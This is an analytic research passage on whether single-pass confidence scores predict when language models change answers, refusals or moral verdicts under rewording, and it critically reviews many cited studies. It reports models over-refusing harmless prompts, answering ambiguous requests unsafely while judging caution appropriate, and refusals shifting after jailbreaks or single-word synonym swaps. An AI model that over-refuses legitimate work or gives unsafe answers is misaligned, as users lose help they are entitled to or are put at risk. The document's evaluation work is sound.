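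This is weaker evidence for a single-pass screen than it first appears. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the top token's probability over all 12 templates, so their confidence score already uses the rewordings whose effect a screen would have to predict. Confidence from one template would probably separate the groups less clearly. Their stability score also counts a change from one wrong option to another as stable, although it is a flip. The averages don't show how much the groups overlap, so we can't calculate an AUROC to compare with the 0.82 from the X-ray test.

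More recent results look less favorable to token entropy, although they bear on flips only indirectly. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied which signals from one model correlate with the difficulty of a math problem, defined as the share of other models that get it wrong. Inconsistency across seven rewordings correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for mean token entropy. Among problems that the model itself had solved, the average correlations were 0.49 for inconsistency and 0.14 for entropy.

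Entropy could still predict inconsistency, because two measures that have correlations of 0.56 and 0.26 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.66 to 0.95. Mean entropy also covers every token of a worked solution, and most of those tokens have little to do with the final choice. The results are a reason to doubt mean entropy as a screen for long answers, but they provide little evidence about a margin read at the point of decision.

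The rewordings in this study also went well beyond light paraphrase and included translating the problem into Chinese and rewriting it as a dialogue. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original correctly with option E. Over the seven versions, it then chose E twice and A three times, and Bao and colleagues could not extract an answer from the other two. Their measure counts a missing answer as a disagreement, so part of the inconsistency may again reflect formatting.

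### Does the confidence score survive rewording?

A screen measures confidence on whichever wording the user chooses. If the score changes a lot between wordings, the screen may pass a question in one form and withhold it in another, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang's results, described earlier, showed that the same answer can have very different token scores after different prompts.

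*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared, for each sentence, a model's probabilities over the answer choices in one wording with its probabilities in another. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, where it was above 0.71. With a correlation below 0.2, a model's confidence on one wording would do little to predict its confidence on another.

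Xia and colleagues reached a more favorable result, but by a gentler test. They evaluated 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. They reworded only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and left the question itself alone. They then scored each method on three properties:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence score across reworded instructions that lead to the same answer.
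- Stability is the same calculation across sampled answers that mean the same thing, with the prompt held fixed.
- Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

The table gives the range over the four datasets for five of the methods. Sequence likelihood, which combines the token probabilities of the answer, is closest to single-pass confidence as defined here. Platt scaling passes that likelihood through a fitted curve. For P(True), the model judges in a second step whether its answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from a small classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

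| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.68–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.70–0.80 |
| P(IK) | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.60–0.66 |

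A robustness of 0.95 means that the score typically varies by about 0.05 when only the instruction changes, which is a lot if most scores lie between 0.9 and 1. In one example, Mistral-123B correctly named titanium under all ten instructions, but the likelihood of its answer ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. A screen with a cut-off of 0.95 would have passed the answer under three instructions and withheld it under seven.

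The robustness figures also leave out the cases that matter most for predicting flips, those in which a different instruction changed the answer. Xia and colleagues compared confidence scores only between instructions that produced the same answer, which made up 64% to 88% of the total, depending on the dataset. High robustness therefore means that confidence is fairly steady when the answer is steady. It doesn't show whether low confidence predicts a change in the answer.

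Robustness also depends on the scale of the score. Platt scaling compresses the likelihoods into a narrower range without changing their order. This raises robustness from about 0.95 to 0.99 but does not change the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Across all methods and models, more robust scores tended to have a lower AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.33.

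### Confidence in the question and confidence in the answer

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show that a confidence score can look good even if it doesn't depend on the answer. They simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, and each of its answers was right with probability 1 − *d*. An estimator that always output 1 − *d* had a calibration error of only 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its sensitivity was zero because it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

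Confidence measures can depend little or not at all on the model's answer. P(IK) does not use the answer by design, and it still had an AUROC of up to 0.82. Stated confidence also changed very little when the answer changed.

This is less of a problem for a flip screen than for error detection. The screen has to find questions whose answers are likely to change, and a score that measures only a question's difficulty might do that well. But if a model answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, such a score gives both answers the same confidence even though one is wrong, so it can't help decide which to trust.

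### Different ways to compute the same score

Even with one model and one wording, token confidence depends on how the researcher computes it. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 0.15 to option B, 0.05 to the other options combined, and 0.80 to words such as "The" that might open a sentence. The raw confidence in B is 0.15. Label normalisation divides this by the total for all the options, 0.20, which gives 0.75.

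*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* computed calibration error with both raw and normalised probabilities for five models on five datasets, using five versions of each prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's calibration error on movie reviews was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. The gap averaged 0.085 when the instruction came before the question and 0.247 when the prompt included three worked examples.

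This matters for flips because a raw score mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to begin the response. A prompt that invites a full sentence can lower raw confidence without making the answer less certain. Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided this problem by keeping only the "Yes" and "No" logits, which has the same effect as label normalisation. Their AUROC of 0.82 might not hold for a system that uses raw probabilities.

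Stated confidence also depends on wording. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet stated their confidence in answers to 100 questions under two versions of the request, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence rating, in some versions asking for a verbal label instead of a number, the robustness of stated confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.91. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answers fixed and changed only the prompt that asked for the rating. The ratings of 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

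## Does confidence predict unstable refusals?

Low confidence probably predicts unstable refusals, but no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would measure the margin between refusing and complying on one wording of a request, then check whether paraphrases change the decision, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did with questions about chest X-rays. Existing studies have separately examined whether a single pass can be used to predict a refusal, how often refusals change when the same prompt is rerun, and how often they change when the prompt is reworded.

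### Reading a refusal from one pass

Most refusals begin with a stock phrase, so the probabilities for the first token of a response indicate whether a refusal is likely. In their paper on *SDialog*, a toolkit for building and analysing conversational agents, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged Llama 3 8B's probability for each possible first token separately over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. On harmful requests, "I" (as in "I cannot assist with that request") averaged 0.95. On harmless requests, the highest average was 0.26, for "Here".

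The probability of "I" averaged 0.95 across the harmful requests, so it can have been 0.5 or less on at most 10% of them. The average of 0.26 for "Here" on the harmless prompts does not show how confident the model was on any single prompt. The model may have been split between several openings on each prompt, or it may have been almost certain of "Here" on a quarter of them and almost certain of other openings on the rest.

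Compliant answers open in many ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's responses to questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with "I". Almost none of the other answers did, and 31.2% of those began with "The" and 28.2% with "To".

Variety in how a compliant answer can open raises token entropy without making the decision less firm, as in the earlier example of a refusal with five possible openings. Suppose that only "I" opens a refusal. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest about evenly between "Here", "The", "To" and "Sure", entropy is 1.43 nats, although the model is very unlikely to refuse. The same problem may partly explain measured differences in entropy. *Safety Instincts* (2025) found that token entropy was low throughout refusals, while unsafe answers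 had higher and more variable entropy. The paper attributes this to confidence learned in safety training, but refusals are also formulaic, and formulaic text has low entropy however close the decision was. A screen based on raw entropy would tend to flag compliant answers, whether or not rephrasing the prompt would change them.

The remedy is to group the openings by decision before computing the margin. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a list of eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and a list of eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "To". It combines the logits in each list by log-sum-exp, raising *e* to the power of each logit, adding the results and taking the logarithm. The difference between the two lists' values is the log of the ratio between their total probabilities, which is a decision margin for the two groups.

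Lists like these need to match how the model opens its answers. The compliance list omits "The", the most common opening of Llama 3.1 8B's compliant answers in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. Burdisso and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every token other than "I" as compliance. Their score is ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability of "I".

The first token of a response can't distinguish "I'm sorry" from "I'm happy to help", so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of whole refusal phrases. This needs no repeated sampling, but the model has to score every phrase after the prompt, and the total misses refusals worded differently.

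### Does the first token match the response?

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, use the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of lists. They assembled about 3,000 chats in four classes: requests that a model should refuse, ordinary requests, greetings and thanks. Their classifier gave each chat the most common class among the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities. It classified 99.4% to 99.8% of chats correctly on five open models, and 97.4% and 97.9% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which provide only the 20 most likely tokens.

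These figures are weaker evidence about refusals than they appear, because the labels came from the source of each prompt, not from the model's responses. Every chat ending in a request from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, counted as a refusal, so the classifier could score well by detecting harmful topics. Some results suggest that it detects more than harmful topics. Some ordinary requests landed near the refusals because they were missing necessary information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved toward the refusals when the system prompt forbade giving the recipe. But the harmful and harmless requests came from very different sources, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on borderline requests, where flips are most likely.

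*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) based its labels on complete responses, which a language model and human reviewers assessed. Llama 3.2 3B failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts in a set of 11,000. Kainan and Zychlinski tested the same model on other harmful prompts and assumed that it would refuse them all. The phrase "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals in the 11,000 responses, but its probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764. Using all the first-token probabilities would probably predict refusal better than using one phrase. Still, a score that often misjudges the response to the original wording is an unreliable basis for predicting the response to a paraphrase.

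The first word of a response sometimes doesn't show whether the model will refuse or answer. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) examined pairs of prompts in which a model refused a harmful request but answered a jailbreak version of it. Both responses began with the same word in 10.0% of 1,018 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and in 5.5% of 1,504 pairs for Gemma 2 2B. These cases were rare for most types of jailbreak but very common for a few.

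Confidence is also harder to measure in models that reason before they respond. Kainan and Zychlinski gave two such models an empty reasoning block and read the next token. That token shows how the model would begin its response without reasoning, but the model may decide differently after reasoning.

### Refusals that change on a rerun

Larsen provides the most detailed evidence on unstable refusals, but he varied the random seed and the temperature, not the wording. His 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the responses.

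To measure how unstable a prompt is, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index, the share of its 20 responses that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted content, for example, got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate is stricter, because a single response with a different label is enough to count:

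| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Flips across all 20 runs | Index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

Many of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. With three labels (refusal, partial answer and full compliance), an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped across the four models. When Larsen treated partial answers as refusals, so that only a change to or from full compliance counted as a flip, the average fell to 11.4%.

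Larsen also measured part of the labelling noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text in all five runs for 154 prompts, but Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the identical responses inconsistently for 9 of those prompts (5.8%). For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only 1 prompt in 643. Labelling errors therefore account for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. This is a minimum because the check covers only prompts with identical responses. A second labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of responses from the two models whose outputs they both labelled. Keeping only the responses on which they agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole difference as labelling noise, because careful judges would also disagree on borderline responses.

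If the first token settled the decision, single-pass confidence would predict these flips almost by definition. With a refusal probability of *p*, five runs at temperature 1 would include both decisions with probability 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 23% when *p* is 0.95 and 91% when it is 0.60. Larsen does not report token probabilities, which would be needed to confirm this directly, but his flip rates at different temperatures provide indirect evidence. Under the same assumption, a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.80 would flip 67% of the time over five runs at temperature 1 but only 5% of the time at 0.3. The observed rates fell much less, from 12.6% to 9.9% for Gemma 3 and from 18.4% to 17.6% for Qwen 3. Prompts with a refusal probability near 0.50 would keep flipping at 0.3, which could explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from labelling noise and from decisions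 the model makes after the first token.

### Which refusals are unstable?

Instability was concentrated in requests where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking, 20% of 30 about misinformation and none of 15 about self-harm. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper doesn't name the model behind them, and together they imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than it reports for any one model.

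Within each model, prompts that got compliant responses more often were also less stable, with rank correlations between compliance and the stability index of −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen concludes that models waver on borderline requests. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because most prompts were refused nearly every time, and for such prompts any compliant response lowers the index. Both quantities also come from the same 20 runs, so the correlation doesn't test whether one can forecast the other.

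Larsen tested one forecast, a logistic regression that used no information from the model. It predicted which prompts were unstable from eight features of their text, such as length, number of sentences and number of sensitive words, with an AUROC of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.78). The most useful features were average word length, number of sensitive words and number of words. Prompts with words such as "hack" or "bomb" were slightly more stable, and prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable.

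Any confidence score should beat this baseline on the same prompts, since otherwise it would do no better than a program that counts words. The 0.73 is not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.82 for X-ray questions, because the 0.73 concerns reruns and the 0.82 concerns paraphrases. Much of the regression's success may also come from recognising copyright requests, which make up a large share of the unstable prompts. A confidence score could do the same, so it would be worth checking whether it still ranks prompts correctly within a single category.

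### Refusals that change with the wording

Paraphrases and other small edits also change whether a model refuses, and average refusal rates can hide how often this happens. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that was not refused.

Newer models often give limited help instead of refusing. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each request had five wordings with the same meaning and the same ambiguity, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers as safe or unsafe. Outright refusals were very rare. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.2% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21.4%, and the answers were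 mixed for the remaining 25.4%.

The 25.4% includes some noise. Most of the models ran at their default temperature, and Uppaal and colleagues did not subtract the rate of flips that occur when the same wording is rerun. The grader was also less reliable on these ambiguous requests than on clearly harmless or harmful ones. In a validation on one model's responses, the grader's harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56.

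First-token confidence would be of little use for such models, because safe and unsafe answers may start the same way and differ only in later details. A model's assessment of a request can also differ from its answer. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. A score based on this initial assessment could therefore indicate high confidence in caution even when the model then answers unsafely.

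For models that do refuse outright, changing a single word can make refusals much less frequent. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, sampling ten responses to each prompt. They used the models' internal activations to find the word that contributed most to refusal, then replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, which suggests that sampling noise explains little of the effect.

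These results support the earlier suspicion that rewording changes some prompts' margins much more than others'. If two harmless prompts have equal margins but one gets its margin from a single alarming word, a paraphrase that drops that word will change its margin much more than a paraphrase of the other prompt would. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose the most influential word, so the average paraphrase probably has a smaller effect.

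The same mechanism may explain why Larsen found that decisions were slightly more stable on prompts with sensitive words. If such words push the margin toward refusal, they move harmful requests further from the boundary and harmless ones closer to it. A higher count of sensitive words would then predict more stable decisions on harmful requests but less stable decisions on harmless ones.

### ParaGuard

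Anyone testing whether confidence predicts over-refusal needs groups of harmless prompts with the same meaning. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection of these called ParaGuard. They drew 2,000 prompts from three existing sets designed to study over-refusal and generated five variants of each by changing words, changing the level of formality, making keywords softer or harsher, or rewriting the whole prompt. A variant had to pass three automatic checks:

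- Its sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with that of the original.
- Its character-level overlap with the original could be at most 0.90, so that it was more than a cosmetic edit.
- A combined risk score from three moderation models had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

This produces about 10,000 prompts. The similarity requirement is fairly loose, and a harsher keyword can change how risky a request appears, so some variants are probably closer to reframings than to paraphrases.

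Each model answered every prompt at temperature 0, under a fixed safety instruction, and a keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't" identified refusals. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues then found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They compared the refused prompt with each of these on three measures. Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of matching tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable the model finds the two prompts as a whole, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The confusion score for a pair is

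0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

The study reports three summaries of these scores. The Confusion Index is the average over all refused prompts, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation:

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
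| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

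Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are different properties. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, for example, refused almost the same number of prompts (499 and 500), but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. This gap exaggerates how much the models differ, because the average Confusion Index ranges only from 0.670 to 0.754 across all nine models. The 0.75 cut-off is near the top of that range, so a small difference in the average produces a large difference in the rate.

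A more basic problem with using the scores to measure inconsistency is that all three components grow as the two prompts become less alike. If a model refused one prompt and accepted another that differed by a single harmless word, the contradiction would be about as clear as possible, but the confusion score would be close to zero.

The study also doesn't report the flip rate, which is the share of paraphrase groups that contain both refusals and acceptances. The nearest accepted prompts come from the whole collection, so they may be variants of a different request. However, the number of refusals limits how high the flip rate can be. Qwen 2.5 refused 204 prompts, so at most 204 of its 2,000 groups, or about 10%, can be mixed. For o3 the limit is about 44%.

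For one model, Mistral 7B, Anonto and colleagues also found that refusals were most common among risky-looking paraphrases, but the Confusion Rate was higher among low-risk prompts that closely resembled the originals. This would matter for a screen because it suggests that the least justified refusals are also the least consistent. But the evidence is weak because the two Confusion Rates, 28% and 59%, represent only about 5 of 18 refusals and 19 of 32.

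ParaGuard's metrics can't predict flips, because computing them requires knowing which prompts the model refused and which it accepted. They also use the probabilities of the user's words, not of the model's response. These probabilities measure how predictable the prompt is, and a model may assign high probability to a prompt's wording and still be about equally likely to refuse or comply. A direct test could use ParaGuard's prompts, measuring the margin between refusing and complying on each original and comparing it with the model's decisions on its variants.

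### The closest existing test

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closest to such a test, but it used stated confidence instead of token probabilities. The study covered 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. For each wording, a model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same text in a new conversation and responded.

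GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests, a flip rate of 25%. The rate was 11% to 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. The study did not rerun the same wording, so some of these flips may not come from the rewording. With three responses per request, the refusal rate for a request can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence that models are rarely truly ambivalent.

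Models predicted their own refusals well overall: Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.9%. On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, accuracy fell to about 78% for Claude and 66% to 69% for GPT-5.2. A model that made the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request could be right at most 67% of the time. Claude's predictions therefore tracked the wording to some extent, while GPT-5.2's accuracy was hardly better than this limit.

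Stated confidence helped identify Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong predictions. Its predictions with the top confidence rating of 5 were wrong 1.7% of the time, and the others about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2's error rates were closer, at 10% and 17%, and 80% of its errors had the top rating, so checking only its less confident predictions would have missed most of them. Gondil doesn't report whether confidence was lower on the requests that flipped. Token probabilities might give a different result, since stated confidence is only loosely related to them.

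## Does confidence predict inconsistent value judgments?

Confidence may predict inconsistent value judgments, but the best evidence measures confidence over repeated runs instead of a single pass. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of moral verdicts, models were more likely to change their verdict after an edit if they had already given mixed verdicts on the unedited text. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of this relationship.

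### How often moral verdicts flip

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information, and then explain its verdict in a paragraph. A language model also rewrote every post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
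- Two point-of-view shifts removed all references to Reddit. One kept the first person and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story about "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues added a hint of guilt, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", or a hint of innocence.

For a smaller sample, they also changed the task format by asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions into the system prompt, or removing the instructions so that the model simply gave advice. The format columns below cover 100 unedited posts per model.

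| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
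| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

On average, surface edits flipped verdicts at a rate slightly below the noise floor, but the two rates are not quite comparable. The noise floor appears to count a post if any of three runs gave a different verdict, while each edited post got only one verdict to compare with the original. When one run in three disagrees, two of the three possible pairs differ. The rate at which two runs of the same post disagree would therefore be about two-thirds of the noise floor, or 5.5% on average and 2.6% for GPT-4.1. So surface edits probably have a small effect, at least on GPT-4.1.

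The point-of-view effect is too large to be noise, but the narrator's voice may not be the only cause. These versions also used different answer labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of Reddit abbreviations such as NTA ("Not the Asshole"). Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that in the self-driving-car dilemmas of Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice. The first-person version also mostly kept the narrator's voice, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not much less than the 27.3% for the third-person version.

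The 55% for free advice is probably too high, because another model sorted the advice into the five verdicts and its agreement with human raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It agreed with them much better on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame. Still, the format changed some judgments, since models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first but in only 9.2% when they gave free advice.

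Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more consistent. The model gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it.

### A forecast from repeated runs

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed sampling entropy from runs 2 to 15 of the unedited posts and counted flips against the verdict from run 1.

The split matters because one odd run could otherwise inflate both the entropy and the number of flips. Suppose a model blames the other party in 14 runs but blames no one in run 1. Including run 1 in the entropy would raise it, and the same run would make every edited version with the usual verdict look like a flip. Entropy and flips would then rise together even if edits had no effect on the model.

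With the split, the correlation between sampling entropy and flip rate was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. Entropy therefore explained about 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates between posts. In a fitted model, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at a normalised entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. (Zero means that all runs agree, and 1 means an even split between all five verdicts.)

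However, the split doesn't remove rerun noise. Over 14 runs, a normalised entropy of 0.4 corresponds to about nine runs with one verdict and five with another. Two runs of such a post would disagree about 46% of the time without any edit, which is within the fitted range of 35% to 55%. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so edits probably cause most of the flips there. Sampling entropy may therefore identify posts with unsteady verdicts without identifying those most sensitive to wording. A study could separate rerun noise from sensitivity to wording by running every version many times and comparing the most common verdicts.

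The fitted rates are also hard to reconcile with the overall flip rate, which was only 12.4% across all 11 edits. The posts used for the fit may have been less stable than the rest.

The original verdict, which takes only one run to obtain, was itself a useful predictor of flips. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time and those that blamed everyone 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other party. (These figures can't all be averages over the same edits, since they imply an overall rate of at least 18%, but the differences are large.) Because the verdict already predicts flips, a confidence score would add little unless it separated stable from unstable posts that received the same verdict.

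### Would the result carry over to a single pass?

A single pass might even work better than 14 runs. At the study's temperature of 0.4, a model that gives its preferred verdict a token probability of 0.95 would choose another verdict less than once in 1,000 runs. If that probability were 0.80, all 14 runs would still agree about 65% of the time. Sampling entropy would often be zero in both cases, but the token probabilities would show that the model is less certain in the second.

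This advantage depends on the first verdict token determining the judgment. That is plausible when the verdict comes before the explanation, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main experiment, but not when it comes after it.

The score is easy to read if the token probabilities are available. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) asks whether an action is acceptable and computes a decision margin between four tokens for yes ("Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes") and four for no, much like the margin between refusal and compliance tokens. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the test items, and differences between such items are easier to see in the margin than in the probability. The paper doesn't test whether the margin predicts flips.

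Even a perfect reading of the margin can miss the effect of wording. Suppose that a model says yes with probability 0.95 to one wording of a question and 0.05 to another. Averaged over the two wordings, it is evenly split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. But each wording on its own has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, and the remaining 0.49 comes from the difference between them:

entropy of the average = average entropy within a wording + divergence between wordings

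A model that is evenly split on both wordings has the same total entropy, but all of it is within the wordings. A single pass measures the entropy within one wording, so it can predict the divergence between wordings only if the two are correlated across prompts.

Models that are confident in their value judgments are not always consistent in them. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured confidence and consistency for 28 models, now old, on 1,367 moral scenarios. Each scenario had six question forms, which combined three templates with two orders of the options. Some models were confident within each form but gave inconsistent answers across forms. Three small OpenAI models did this even on easy scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, because their answers depended on the template and on which option came first. Scherrer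 and colleagues estimated confidence from 5 to 10 sampled answers, not from token probabilities. They also compared whole models, so the scenarios where a given model is less confident could still be the ones where it is less consistent.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) splits uncertainty about trolley dilemmas in a similar way, but uses dropout to vary the model instead of varying the wording. Dropout mainly increased disagreement between passes. The average entropy within a pass hardly changed, so a score from one pass would have missed most of the added uncertainty.

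### More flips, but more assertive explanations

Point-of-view shifts are a harder test for a confidence screen than surface edits, because they change many more verdicts. About 38% of the posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data were stable under surface edits but flipped under a point-of-view shift. The margin model predicts this pattern if point-of-view shifts move the margins further than surface edits do. A screen tuned on surface edits would then pass many posts that flip when the point of view changes. The published correlations appear to combine all the edits, so they don't show how well sampling entropy predicts point-of-view flips.

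The explanations might suggest that the models became more confident. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words that signal certainty, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and subtracted those that signal doubt, such as "perhaps" and "might". The balance shifted toward certainty by 0.048 words per 100 in the first-person version and 0.082 in the third-person version. These two versions had the largest shifts toward certainty of any kind of edit, and also the most flips.

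The shift of 0.082 per 100 words is small, though. It amounts to one extra "clearly", or one fewer "perhaps", in about 1,200 words, and each explanation was only a paragraph long. Assertive language also differs from token probability. A model may write "clearly" because it adopts a more formal style when responding to a neutral third-person report, even if another verdict was nearly as probable. The shift was also measured in explanations of the reworded posts, while a screen would measure confidence on the original wording. The result is a good reason not to use a model's tone to judge whether its verdict is stable, but it provides little evidence about token probabilities.

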